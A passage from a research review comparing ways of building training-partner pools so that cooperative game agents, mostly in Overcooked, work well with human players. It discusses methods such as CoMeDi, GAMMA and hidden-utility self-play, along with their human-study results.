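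Sabotage fell to between 0.05 and 0.1 times a game, and the agents were poor matches only where their conventions really clashed. The agent trained to differ from a bot that gives hints about card numbers scored an average of 2.2 with that bot, but 19.8 with a bot that prefers hints about colours. However, the method takes a lot of compute and needs hidden information to reinterpret, and Overcooked has none.

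Sarkar and colleagues therefore developed CoMeDi for games in which both players see everything. It adds conventions one at a time. The first comes from ordinary self-play, and each new convention $\pi_n$ maximises

$$S(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha S(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta S_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention most compatible with it. The last term is the score in "mixed-play". The program chooses a random moment in the game, and until then it picks each player's action at random from either the new convention or the old one. From that moment on, the new convention plays with a copy of itself and tries to score as much as it can. If it finds an unclaimed plate in a strange place, its partner may be a stranger or may be a copy that is about to cooperate, so sabotage becomes a costly gamble.

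The weight $\beta$ has to be set correctly. The researchers tested this in a game where two players on a line of five spaces try to land on the same space twice, for a maximum score of 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so a player that steps off is sabotaging the game.

| Weight on mixed-play | Score with itself | Score with the first convention | Games in which a player steps off | Games played perfectly with the first convention |
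| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

With no mixed-play, the second convention had the lowest score with the first, as the incompatibility reward encourages, but this was partly because it jumped off the line. With too much mixed-play, it started to resemble the first convention.

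Mixed-play resembles the experiment in which Gessler and colleagues started self-play from situations that arose between separately trained agents. Both give an agent practice at continuing a game that a stranger has disturbed. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) train a model to predict how the game unfolds, then use it to simulate self-play from situations that occur between different partners. This removed the need for mixed-play and still produced partners that did not sabotage. CoMeDi partners therefore have two advantages over LIPO partners, in that they act in good faith and have seen more of the game.

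*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) treats sabotage as still unsolved and proposes a stricter rule, under which a partner's policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. Its example resembles the button game with a third button added, which loses both players a point whatever the other does. An unrestricted adversary always presses the third button, and the cooperator can learn nothing from that. Under the rule, the adversary may only press left or right, because the third button is never a best response. A cooperator that favours left then meets partners who press right, and learns to mix the two.

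To apply the rule, they give each partner a helper agent. The partner learns only to score well with its helper, and the helper learns behavior that makes the partner, once it adapts, a bad match for the others. In their experiments, the resulting agents avoided sabotage in several cooperative games. In theory, the rule can still allow sabotage in kitchens like Forced Coordination. If one cook never moves, the pair scores zero whatever the other does, so every policy, including sabotage, is a best response to that cook.

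### CoMeDi with human partners

Sarkar and colleagues tested four agents with 25 people in 40-second games of Overcooked. One was a plain self-play agent. The other three each learned from a different set of eight partners. One set came from ADAP, a method that rewards different actions, another from the incompatibility reward without mixed-play, and the third from full CoMeDi. The table gives the results in Coordination Ring, along with the number of dishes each agent served when it played with a copy of itself.

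| Source of the partners | Average score with people | Dishes with a copy of itself | Worst and best partner in the pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (self-play) | 2.08 | 3.47 | |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 1.90 | 0 and 4.97 |
| Incompatibility only | 2.48 | 3.06 | 2.75 and 4.56 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 5.36 | 4.92 and 5.99 |

The CoMeDi agent did significantly better than the other three (p < 0.001) and slightly better than an expert human partner, whose average was 3.25 (p = 0.045). People also rated it highest. But it was by far the best cook of the four even without a stranger to adapt to, so part of its lead may come from skill. Skill can't explain the whole lead, because the self-play agent did better than the incompatibility-only agent when each played with itself but worse with people.

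These agents also learned from their pools in an unusual way. They trained in self-play while imitating what each partner does in its own games, rather than practising with the partners. A weak partner is a bad example for an agent that learns by imitation, and the ADAP pool contained at least one partner that served nothing. Adding snapshots to a pool used this way would presumably do harm, unlike in Fictitious Co-Play.

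The researchers then checked which conventions people used. Of 5,000 situations from the games with people, 2,349 clearly matched one of the eight conventions. Half of these matched the first, the one ordinary self-play had found, a quarter matched the third and 15 percent matched the eighth. Three conventions almost never came up. Twenty of the 25 participants followed the first convention more than any other, but nobody followed only one throughout. Coordination Ring may have few conventions that people find natural, in which case a long list of incompatible ones would bring diminishing returns.

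Sarkar and colleagues did not compare CoMeDi with Fictitious Co-Play. They say Fictitious Co-Play requires a person to select diverse agents by hand, but it uses random seeds and chooses snapshots by an automatic rule, so it would have been a fair baseline.

### Which of these pools include weaker partners

| Method | What earns a partner extra reward | Snapshots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum entropy training | Actions the population rarely takes | Three per agent |
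| TrajeDi | Games unlike the other partners' games | Three per agent in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, who added them |
| LIPO | A low score with the most compatible other partner | None described |
| CoMeDi | A low score with the most compatible earlier convention | None, only eight finished conventions |
| ADVERSITY | A low score with one chosen agent | None, only fully trained agents |

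The methods based on incompatibility aim for partners that are all good at the game. Cui and colleagues explain that beginners and intermediate players can be useful too, but that they concentrated on experts because weaker players can usually be taken from earlier snapshots of a trained agent. On that view, skill and strategy are separate sources of variety, and a pool could include both. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman et al., 2023) presents a similar method and reports gains with unfamiliar partners that were themselves near-optimal. Such a test can't show whether training with varied experts prepares an agent for someone who is still learning.

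The newest approach varies strategy using descriptions in words instead of a statistical measure. Teiletche and colleagues generate descriptions of different behaviours, then turn each into a program that can play. Cooperators trained with these programs did better than those from earlier population methods in all four environments tested, and the variety mainly improved their results with the worst-matched partners. The researchers have not yet tested these cooperators with people.

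*ROTATE* (2025) comes closest to testing how competent the partners should be. It repeatedly creates new partners that expose the cooperator's weaknesses, and two weights control how strongly each partner must also be able to cooperate. Higher weights gave higher scores during training, but the cooperator did best with unfamiliar partners when the weights were intermediate.

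## Later comparisons with human partners

Researchers who propose a new way of making partners usually reimplement the older methods themselves, and they have little reason to tune them as carefully as their own method. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) also proposed their own method, hidden-utility self-play, but they gave the competing methods equal resources and got unusually good results from them. Their experiments are therefore a fairer test than most of whether rewarding varied strategies improves a snapshot pool.

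### Three methods with equal pools

Yu and colleagues reimplemented Fictitious Co-Play, maximum entropy training and TrajeDi. In each kitchen, they trained 12 partners per method and kept the initial, middle and final snapshots of each, which gave every method a pool of 36 partners. Every cooperator had memory and trained for 100 million steps, with equal time alongside each of the 36 partners in its pool.

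The table gives average scores with the human proxies that Carroll and colleagues made, for each of a cook's two starting positions. The third column gives the best score that Yu and colleagues found in earlier papers.

| Kitchen | Position | Best earlier score | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | TrajeDi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | First | 141.1 | 282.8 | 291.7 | 289.3 |
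| | Second | 84.6 | 203.8 | 203.4 | 194.2 |
| Coordination Ring | First | 92.7 | 161.3 | 161.8 | 150.8 |
| | Second | 107.3 | 161.0 | 164.2 | 142.1 |
| Counter Circuit | First | 54.5 | 95.9 | 108.8 | 60.1 |
| | Second | 55.8 | 92.7 | 111.1 | 53.7 |

Maximum entropy training is clearly ahead of Fictitious Co-Play only in Counter Circuit, by 13 and 18 points, which is a bit less than the score for one soup. TrajeDi is far behind there. As in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, all three pools contained snapshots, so we can't tell from these scores whether strategic variety could replace skill variety.

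TrajeDi may have done poorly partly because of how Yu and colleagues adapted it, training the cooperator after the partners instead of alongside them. They also list only one weight for the diversity bonus, and another might have worked better.

The lead of maximum entropy training also depends on a change in how partners are sampled. Zhao and colleagues drew the hardest partners most often and found that this helped. Yu and colleagues, who describe the rule as favouring weak partners, tried it and went back to equal sampling. With the rule, scores in Counter Circuit fell from 108.8 to 94.4 in the first position and from 111.1 to 99.8 in the second, so most of the advantage over Fictitious Co-Play disappeared. In the second position of Asymmetric Advantages, the rule raised the score from 203.4 to 218.8. Extra practice with weak partners may therefore help in some kitchens and hurt in others.

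Doubling the pools to 72 partners improved all three methods only slightly, if at all. Each cooperator had only one kitchen to learn, which may be why 12 training runs were enough.

The biggest differences in the table are between the old and new scores. In the first position of Coordination Ring, Fictitious Co-Play scored 69 points more than the best earlier result and half a point less than maximum entropy training. Implementation details mattered far more than the choice between these two methods.

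This also affects how other papers' results should be read. Li and colleagues report that COLE, which grows its pool one agent at a time, beat their own implementations of Fictitious Co-Play and maximum entropy training in all five standard kitchens when paired with the human proxy. The best version of COLE scored 128.8 in Coordination Ring and 82.0 in Counter Circuit, averaged over both positions. The Fictitious Co-Play cooperator that Yu and colleagues built averaged about 161 and 94 in those kitchens with the same kind of proxy.

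Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. Two of the kitchens were new and included tomatoes. The volunteers played freely with four agents and ranked them, then played 24 games for points.

In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all the methods scored about the same with people, and Yu and colleagues think the teams had reached the highest possible scores. In Counter Circuit, maximum entropy training scored highest of the three older methods, at about 134 points. In one of the tomato kitchens, TrajeDi averaged 323.5, maximum entropy training 320.6 and Fictitious Co-Play 316.8, which is practically a tie.

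The rankings after free play separated the agents more clearly. In Coordination Ring, where people complained most about being blocked, they ranked the maximum entropy agent first. The Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi agents tended to fetch a plate as soon as a pot was full and wait beside it, and they did not step aside when the person needed to pass. So an entropy bonus may make a snapshot-trained cooperator easier to work with even where it does not raise the score, though only 12 people ranked the agents in each kitchen.

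### GAMMA and the return of human data

A pool of 36 partners is still small. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to fill the gaps between the pool's members with GAMMA, a method that learns a model that can produce new partners resembling mixtures of those it was trained on.

The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarises how one player behaved in a short list of numbers, $z$. The decoder receives $z$ and what the player has seen and done so far, $h_t$, and predicts the player's next action $a_t$. In the standard form of this method, training maximises

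$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t \ln p(a_t\mid z,h_t)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau),\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution over $z$ and $p$ is the decoder's distribution over actions. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the summaries close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution should also describe a plausible player.

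To train the model on artificial partners, Liang and colleagues paired the members of a pool with one another and recorded 100,000 games. They then trained the cooperator by reinforcement learning, drawing a new $z$ before each game and having the decoder play as the partner that $z$ describes. If some members of the pool are slow and others fast, the model can produce partners of intermediate speed, which three fixed snapshots per run do not provide.

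Liang and colleagues used human recordings to steer the same model. They averaged the $z$ values of the recorded people and drew new partners from around that average. They also trained the decoder further on the recordings. They had little human data, roughly 15,000 to 18,000 steps in each of the two kitchens they used with people.

Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent in random order. The games used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a variant called Multi-strategy Counter. In the second, players can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table shows average scores with people. "Direct" means that the cooperator practised with the pool itself or, for human recordings, with a behavioural clone.

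| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy training | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum entropy pool and human recordings | | 91.1 | | 93.1 |

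These results reverse those of the original study, in which the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups with people than a clone-trained agent did. Here the clone-trained agent scored about twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent in Counter Circuit and two and a half times as much in the other kitchen.

The small size of the snapshot pool, three versions of each of eight agents, can't fully explain the cooperator's weak play with people. After the generative model learned from the same 24 partners, the cooperator's score more than doubled in one kitchen and nearly doubled in the other. The games between those partners evidently contained useful variety, but practicing directly with the partners had not taught the cooperator to play well with people.

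CoMeDi allows the clearest comparison between variety in conventions and variety from snapshots, because its pool had eight incompatible conventions and no snapshots. It beat Fictitious Co-Play by 31 points in Counter Circuit and lost by 7 in Multi-strategy Counter. CoMeDi is designed to find different strategies, but its partners in Multi-strategy Counter never learned the most obvious one, using tomatoes. Liang and colleagues explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook can spoil each other's soup beyond repair, which CoMeDi's training discourages.

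Human data helped more in one kitchen than in the other. In Multi-strategy Counter, plain practice with a clone beat direct practice with any artificial pool, but in Counter Circuit, direct practice with the maximum entropy pool beat practice with the clone. Combining that pool with human recordings gave the highest average in both kitchens, although its lead over the clone-trained agent in Multi-strategy Counter was not statistically significant (p = 0.426).

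The small p-values elsewhere in the study, some below $10^{-100}$, probably overstate the evidence. If a soup was worth the usual 20 points, a game could only score 0, 20, 40 and so on. An average of 26.24 then implies a standard deviation of at least 9.3, so the reported standard error of 0.96 requires more than 90 games with that agent in one kitchen. There were only 80 participants, so some probably played with it there more than once, and their games were not independent. The largest gaps would very likely remain significant after correcting for this, but smaller ones might not.

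Later work has used GAMMA as a benchmark. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a study with 119 people, who each played three four-minute games in one kitchen. An agent that infers its partner's strategy scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and a best response to a partner pool. Judging from the degrees of freedom, the score analysis included about 86 participants after exclusions.

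### Many kitchens and many partners

Cross-Environment Co-Play, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, keeps the snapshots and varies the kitchen as well. A program generates kitchens with onions, pots and serving counters in different places. In the first stage, each partner learns by self-play across these kitchens. In the second, the cooperator practises with early, middle and late snapshots of six partners, also in many kitchens. It maximises

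$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_p}\left[S(\pi_c,\pi_p;m)\right]$$

where $m$ is a randomly drawn kitchen and $S$ is the pair's expected return in it. The cooperator also learns to predict the next state of the game, the task that may have helped it recognise its partner's skill.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. Five of the agents each came from a different method: Fictitious Co-Play, maximum entropy training, CoMeDi, PACE (which rewards the cooperator for identifying its partner), and self-play across many kitchens.

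Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than all five. People also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas each of the four single-kitchen agents had trained in the kitchen where it was tested.

The result shows that a snapshot pool can be part of a very good method, but the human study doesn't isolate what the pool contributed. The closest comparison, self-play across many kitchens, lacked both the partner pool and the prediction task. When Zhang and colleagues removed that task from their method, its cross-play scores fell. They also report that an earlier attempt to combine varied partners with varied kitchens performed poorly with standard networks. The pool may therefore help only when the cooperator can make sense of such varied experience.

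A simpler game, in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals whose positions vary, gives some independent reason to think that partners matter. With new partners and new goal positions, agents trained by self-play across many layouts earned about half as much as those trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play. The self-play agents had still formed conventions, even though their training environment varied.

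### Measured variety and human scores

If the variety of the pool were the main cause of success, the most varied pools should produce the best cooperators. Zhang and colleagues scored four pools on $D$, their measure of how differently partners would act in the same situation. The last column below comes from Liang and colleagues, who trained their cooperators separately, so the comparison is only rough.

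| Pool | Average $D$ in five kitchens | $D$ in Counter Circuit | Human score in Counter Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 0.299 | 0.334 | |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.309 | 0.377 | 26.2 |
| Maximum entropy training | 0.336 | 0.366 | 76.2 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.493 | 56.9 |

The variety of the training partners does not by itself explain how well the methods ranked with people. CoMeDi had the most varied partners, but its cooperator did worse with people than the one from maximum entropy training. In Counter Circuit, the Fictitious Co-Play and maximum entropy pools were about equally varied, yet the cooperators trained with them differed by 50 points when paired with people. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the least varied partners in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, the two kitchens where it scored higher with people than every other method.

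An average can also hide near-duplicates. In Forced Coordination, the two most similar partners in the maximum entropy pool differed by 0.005 on the pairwise version of the measure, compared with 0.112 for the closest pair in the Fictitious Co-Play pool.

These figures probably leave out most of the skill variety. Zhang and colleagues measured eight agents per method but do not say whether any were early snapshots. Their own method had eight partners, six for practice and two held back for testing, which suggests they measured one finished agent per training run. If so, 0.309 describes the seeds in a Fictitious Co-Play pool, not the full range of beginners, middling players and experts.

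Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues say whether their maximum entropy pools kept the snapshots that the original method includes. If they did, the good results of those pools are partly evidence for skill variety.

### COLE and influence-based steering

In the human study of COLE, each participant played two games in each of the five standard kitchens, one with COLE and one with an agent trained by self-play, population play, Fictitious Co-Play or maximum entropy training. COLE had the highest average scores in Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. All the methods except self-play did about equally well in Cramped Room, and maximum entropy training was slightly ahead in Coordination Ring.

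COLE creates each new partner by training the latest one further, and it keeps the old versions in the pool. This makes the pool a series of past versions of one improving agent, which probably vary a good deal in skill. COLE's result therefore does not show that strategic variety works better than snapshots.

Li and colleagues also tested the agents with one another. They used two groups of expert partners, which they describe as differing only in the version of COLE included. In Counter Circuit, Fictitious Co-Play beat maximum entropy training by 60.3 to 21.3 in one group and lost by 46.5 to 76.7 in the other. Replacing one partner should not reverse the order by such large margins, so these averages seem very noisy.

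Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that a cooperator needs more guidance than a varied pool provides. Their method, influence-based team steering, starts with five teams trained with an entropy bonus. Agents in these teams get an extra reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully within the next four steps. For example, an agent might put an onion where its partner can reach it.

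A second network then learns to recognise which of the five teams a game resembles. If it gives team $m$ probability $p_t(m)$ at time $t$, and $q_m$ is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the current game has an estimated quality of

$$Q_t=\sum_{m=1}^{5}p_t(m)\,q_m$$

The cooperator's bonus is proportional to $\max(Q_{t+10}-Q_t,\,0)$, so the cooperator is rewarded when the game looks more like a strong team's play ten steps later.

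Of the thirty people in the human study, ten played alone with an agent and twenty played in pairs with an agent. Everyone played in three kitchens with agents trained with the new method, maximum entropy training and GAMMA. In a kitchen that requires a long chain of steps before any soup is ready, single players averaged 251.4 with the new method, 217.0 with maximum entropy training (p = 0.039) and 173.7 with GAMMA (p = 0.0039). If the test was two-sided, 0.0039 is the smallest p-value possible with ten people after correction for two comparisons, so all ten did better with the new method than with GAMMA.

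Teams of three also scored significantly higher in Forced Coordination with the new method (479.1) than with the two rival methods (435.1 and 423.0). The new method had no significant advantage over either rival in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size.

GAMMA learned from a maximum entropy pool here, but in both of these settings it scored lower on average than an agent trained directly with such a pool. Liang and colleagues found the opposite order in both of their kitchens. Sheng and Paleja did not test the difference they found for significance, and they had only ten people or teams per condition, but the conflicting results leave the ranking unsettled.

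The human study excluded Fictitious Co-Play, which had done worse in simulation. With partners played by a language model given an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic personality, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 110.6, compared with 133.7 for maximum entropy training, 158.6 for GAMMA and 186.9 for the new method. It is unclear how well these personalities represent human players.

### Why human proxies can mislead

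Researchers have often ruled out agents that scored poorly with a human proxy before testing them with people. Yu and colleagues checked how well the proxies cover human behaviour by calculating, for each recorded game, the share of onions a player put in the pot and the share of soups that player delivered. The proxies' games covered only a small part of the range in people's games. For example, some people did nearly all of one job, which a clone that averages over everyone's habits will rarely do.

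Changing the partner can reverse the ranking of methods. In Counter Circuit, TrajeDi scored far below Fictitious Co-Play when each was paired with the proxy. When Yu and colleagues instead paired them with a simple program that keeps putting onions on the counters, TrajeDi scored 82.0 and Fictitious Co-Play 63.7. Neither partner is human, but the reversal shows that a low score with one fixed partner is a poor reason to dismiss a method.

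Tests with proxies also favour agents trained with clones. With a proxy in Counter Circuit, the version of GAMMA that used human recordings learned faster than the clone-trained agent but ended up no better. The method's largest benefit appeared only in tests with people, where this version scored 91.1 and the clone-trained agent scored 53.5.

### People adapt, and studies differ

People learn during an experiment, which a frozen proxy cannot reproduce. In the study by Liang and colleagues, about half of the participants had described themselves as Overcooked novices, and scores rose as participants played more games. Randomising the order of the agents keeps this learning from favouring one method, but practice can still shrink the differences between agents, because a person who has learned the game can do more of the work alone.

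People also adapt to the agent's habits. Li and colleagues found that their maximum entropy agent always went anticlockwise in Coordination Ring, and that people soon noticed and adjusted to it. They rated its teamwork highly and scored well, though the agent had not adjusted to them. This is real cooperation from the person's point of view, and predictability is useful in a partner. But a good score with people in that kitchen is weak evidence that training with a varied pool taught the agent to adapt.

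The agent's speed also affects how much of the score depends on the person. Yu and colleagues made their agents wait seven steps before each action, because people in earlier tests felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could contribute little. Sheng and Paleja had the game wait until every player had chosen an action. Because of such differences, raw scores from different studies are not comparable. In Counter Circuit, agents trained with the maximum entropy method averaged about 134 with people in Yu and colleagues' study and 76 in Liang and colleagues' study, even though the second study built on the first one's code.

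Most of the evidence also comes from a few kitchens. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, nearly all of maximum entropy training's advantage over Fictitious Co-Play comes from Counter Circuit. Liang and colleagues used Counter Circuit and a kitchen derived from it, and Counter Circuit was one of the two kitchens that Zhang and colleagues used. A method could therefore appear to work better with people in general just because it suits passing onions across a central counter.

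### The missing trial

Whether snapshots help when the partners already have varied strategies is a separate question from whether varied strategies help when the pool already has snapshots. The available methods include ones that use both, either one alone, and neither.

| | Finished partners only | Finished partners and snapshots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seeds | Fictitious Co-Play with its snapshots removed | Fictitious Co-Play |
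| Reward for varied strategies | CoMeDi | Maximum entropy training |

Strouse and colleagues used human partners to compare the two pools in the top row, and found that snapshots helped a great deal. Yu and colleagues compared the two in the right-hand column. A reward for varied strategies helped in Counter Circuit but made little difference to scores elsewhere. Liang and colleagues compared Fictitious Co-Play with CoMeDi, which differ in both respects, and which one did better depended on the kitchen.

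No published human trial seems to have tested all four combinations with the same code, pool size and participants. The gap in the bottom row matters most, because filling it would show whether the two kinds of variety are substitutes. If, for example, snapshots added two soups a game to a pool of random seeds but almost nothing to a pool with deliberately varied strategies, a designer could choose whichever kind is easier to produce. If snapshots added two soups in both cases, a good pool would need both kinds.

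Such a trial would be fairly cheap by the standards of this field. Researchers could train 36 partners with a diversity reward and 36 without. From each group, they would make one pool of all 36 finished partners and another of three snapshots from each of 12 partners. They would then train an otherwise identical cooperator on each of the four pools and have every participant play with all four cooperators.

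Recent studies come close to comparing snapshots with varied strategies in pools of equal size, but none does so. Ahmad and colleagues combined snapshots and partners with different styles in one pool, but did not compare it with pools that had only one of the two. Simmons and colleagues used pools of equal size, but compared snapshots with partners that had human-like limits, not varied strategies. Their planned human study will let them compare its ranking of the agents directly with the ranking from cross-play, which would at least show whether the agents that do best in cross-play also do best with people.

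## Preferences and conventions that snapshots leave out

Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned from the same reward, which is points for delivering soup. Early snapshots score lower than late ones, and a bonus for varied strategies leads partners to score in different ways, but training pushes all of them to score as many points as possible. A person may care about something else, such as cooking a favourite recipe or leaving the serving to the other cook.

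### The tomato cook

Yu and colleagues built a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show the problem. Three onions make a soup in 20 steps and three tomatoes make one in 10, and both soups are worth 20 points. But the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is the better choice. A soup that mixes the two is worth nothing, so the cooks have to agree on an ingredient.

When the researchers trained a Fictitious Co-Play pool in this kitchen, every partner settled on onion soup. More seeds or snapshots would probably not have helped, because tomato soup takes longer to earn the same points and training steers each run away from it. The cooperator also learned to cook only onion soup. When a person began a tomato soup, the cooperator added onions and ruined it.

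The cooperator's practice reward in this kitchen included a bonus for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and the partner wasn't already carrying one, so the reward was not the problem. But with a pool of onion cooks as partners, the cooperator would hardly ever have had a chance to earn that bonus.

### Hidden-utility self-play

The method that Yu and colleagues proposed, hidden-utility self-play, gives each partner a reward of its own. The reward is a weighted sum of events in the game:

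$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Here $\phi_k$ indicates whether event $k$, such as putting an onion in a pot, happens at this step, and $w_k$ is a randomly chosen weight. The partner trains with a companion that receives the ordinary game reward. Ideally, both learn until neither could increase its own reward by changing only its own behaviour. The partner then joins the pool, and the cooperator later trains with it on the ordinary reward.

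In the onion-only kitchens, the partner's reward function has six weights. Taking an onion, putting an onion in a pot and picking up a finished soup can each have a weight of −10, 0 or 10. Taking a dish can have a weight of 0 or 10, and delivering a soup −10 or 0. The last weight determines whether the partner receives the game's own points. This gives 216 possible reward functions. One has a positive weight for putting onions in pots and a negative weight for picking up soup, which should produce a cook who leaves all the serving to others.

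Different rewards often lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers trained 36 such partners and kept 18. They started with one at random and repeatedly added the partner that most increased

$$\sum_{i,j\in S}\sum_k c_k\left|E_k^{(i)}-E_k^{(j)}\right|$$

where $S$ is the set of partners kept so far, $E_k^{(i)}$ is how often event $k$ happens in partner $i$'s games, and $c_k$ puts common and rare events on the same scale. The other half of the 36-member pool consisted of snapshots from six maximum entropy partners.

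Yu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward exists that would produce it. The proof works backwards from the behaviour, assigning higher values to whatever the person does most, so it covers random actions as well as a real preference, such as one for tomatoes. It doesn't show that six weights on kitchen events capture what people want.

### Tests with scripted partners

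The researchers then wrote simple programs with strong habits and paired them with the trained cooperators. The table gives the average scores for some of them.

| Kitchen | What the scripted partner does | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | Hidden-utility self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots half the time, delivers soup the other half | 177.9 | 180.4 | 234.6 |
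| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 225.8 | 317.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots | 334.8 | 330.5 | 376.8 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on counters | 57.0 | 53.0 | 78.5 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on counters | 109.1 | 124.0 | 121.2 |

With the partner that only placed tomatoes, the Fictitious Co-Play cooperator delivered less than one soup a game on average, while the new cooperator delivered about 14. The maximum entropy cooperator did little better than Fictitious Co-Play, so rewarding unusual actions also failed to provide useful practice with tomato cooks. The gap was much smaller in every other row, and the new method had no advantage in Coordination Ring.

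The scripts favour hidden-utility self-play to some extent, because they are built from the same events that its random rewards encourage or discourage, such as placing tomatoes or picking up dishes. Yu and colleagues checked that no script matched a partner in the pool, and by event counts the scripts were more unusual than the pool's members. But a person whose habits are unrelated to the events that the rewards target would be a harder test.

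### What people preferred and what they scored

The study had 60 volunteers, over 90 percent of whom had never played Overcooked. In their rankings after free play, they clearly favoured the hidden-utility agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring. In Distant Tomato, they generally agreed that it was the best partner.

When they played for points, the average scores over both starting positions were:

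| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Hidden-utility self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 383 |

The two large gains came in kitchens where the new agent cooperated in ways the others rarely did. In Counter Circuit, it passed onions across the middle counter more often than the other agents did. In Many Orders, which has three pots, it picked up 5.6 soups a game from the middle pot, compared with 1.9 for the Fictitious Co-Play agent.

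In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored slightly higher than the new agent, though scores varied so much between games that the difference may be chance. The new agent still behaved as intended, correctly adding about 1.4 tomatoes a game to pots that already held some, which the other agents never did, and spoiling fewer tomato soups. Going along with a person who wants the slower recipe may lower the score. People told to maximise their score also have a good reason to give up tomatoes, and an onion-only agent is then a fine partner.

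A pool of reward-seeking partners may be enough only when people share the game's goal. The study can't show how often people don't share that goal in practice, because it had 12 people per kitchen and some of them probably cooked tomatoes during free play just to see what would happen.

### Do preference partners need ordinary ones?

Yu and colleagues tested changes to the pool with the human proxy. They recommend including some ordinary reward-seeking partners, because the version without them did worse in Counter Circuit, the hardest of the three kitchens they used. These are average scores over both positions:

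| Pool | Size | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 filtered preference partners, 18 ordinary partners | 36 | 160 | 107 |
| 36 unfiltered preference partners | 36 | 158 | 97 |
| 36 unfiltered preference partners, 18 ordinary partners | 54 | 139 | 84 |

The first two pools differ in both filtering and ordinary partners, so either could explain the 10-point loss. The last two differ only in ordinary partners, and adding them lowered the score in both kitchens. Perhaps ordinary partners help only after near-duplicates are removed, but that is hard to explain, and there is little evidence for the advice to include them. Only the ordinary half included snapshots, so the experiment can't separate the value of a preference for soup from the value of varied skill.

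The unusual partners also made learning harder. With only 50 or 100 games running in parallel, the final cooperator's training became unstable, and in three of the kitchens it broke down. Yu and colleagues ran 300 games in parallel. Knott and colleagues' planners, which differed in many ways at once, may have caused similar problems.

### Partners who do part of the job

PopGen, developed by Teiletche and colleagues, also produces partners that do not all play for the highest score. A language model proposes more descriptions of behaviour than it needs, selects the best, and writes each of those as a program. One description might be a cook who only takes onions to the pot. A second model checks whether the program's play fits the description, and a third suggests corrections if it doesn't.

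The researchers tested their Overcooked cooperators with four partners they had designed without a language model, each of which does only part of the work. "Load" fills pots with onions, "load and start" also turns them on, and neither serves soup. "Fetch and serve" and "wait and serve" deliver finished soup but don't handle onions. The reward includes points for intermediate steps, so a team can score without delivering anything.

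| Training partners | Load | Load and start | Fetch and serve | Wait and serve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished self-play partners | 12 | 242 | 0 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 12 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | 17 | 113 | 2 | 2 |
| CoMeDi | 11 | 81 | 141 | 112 |
| PopGen | 36 | 341 | 53 | 53 |

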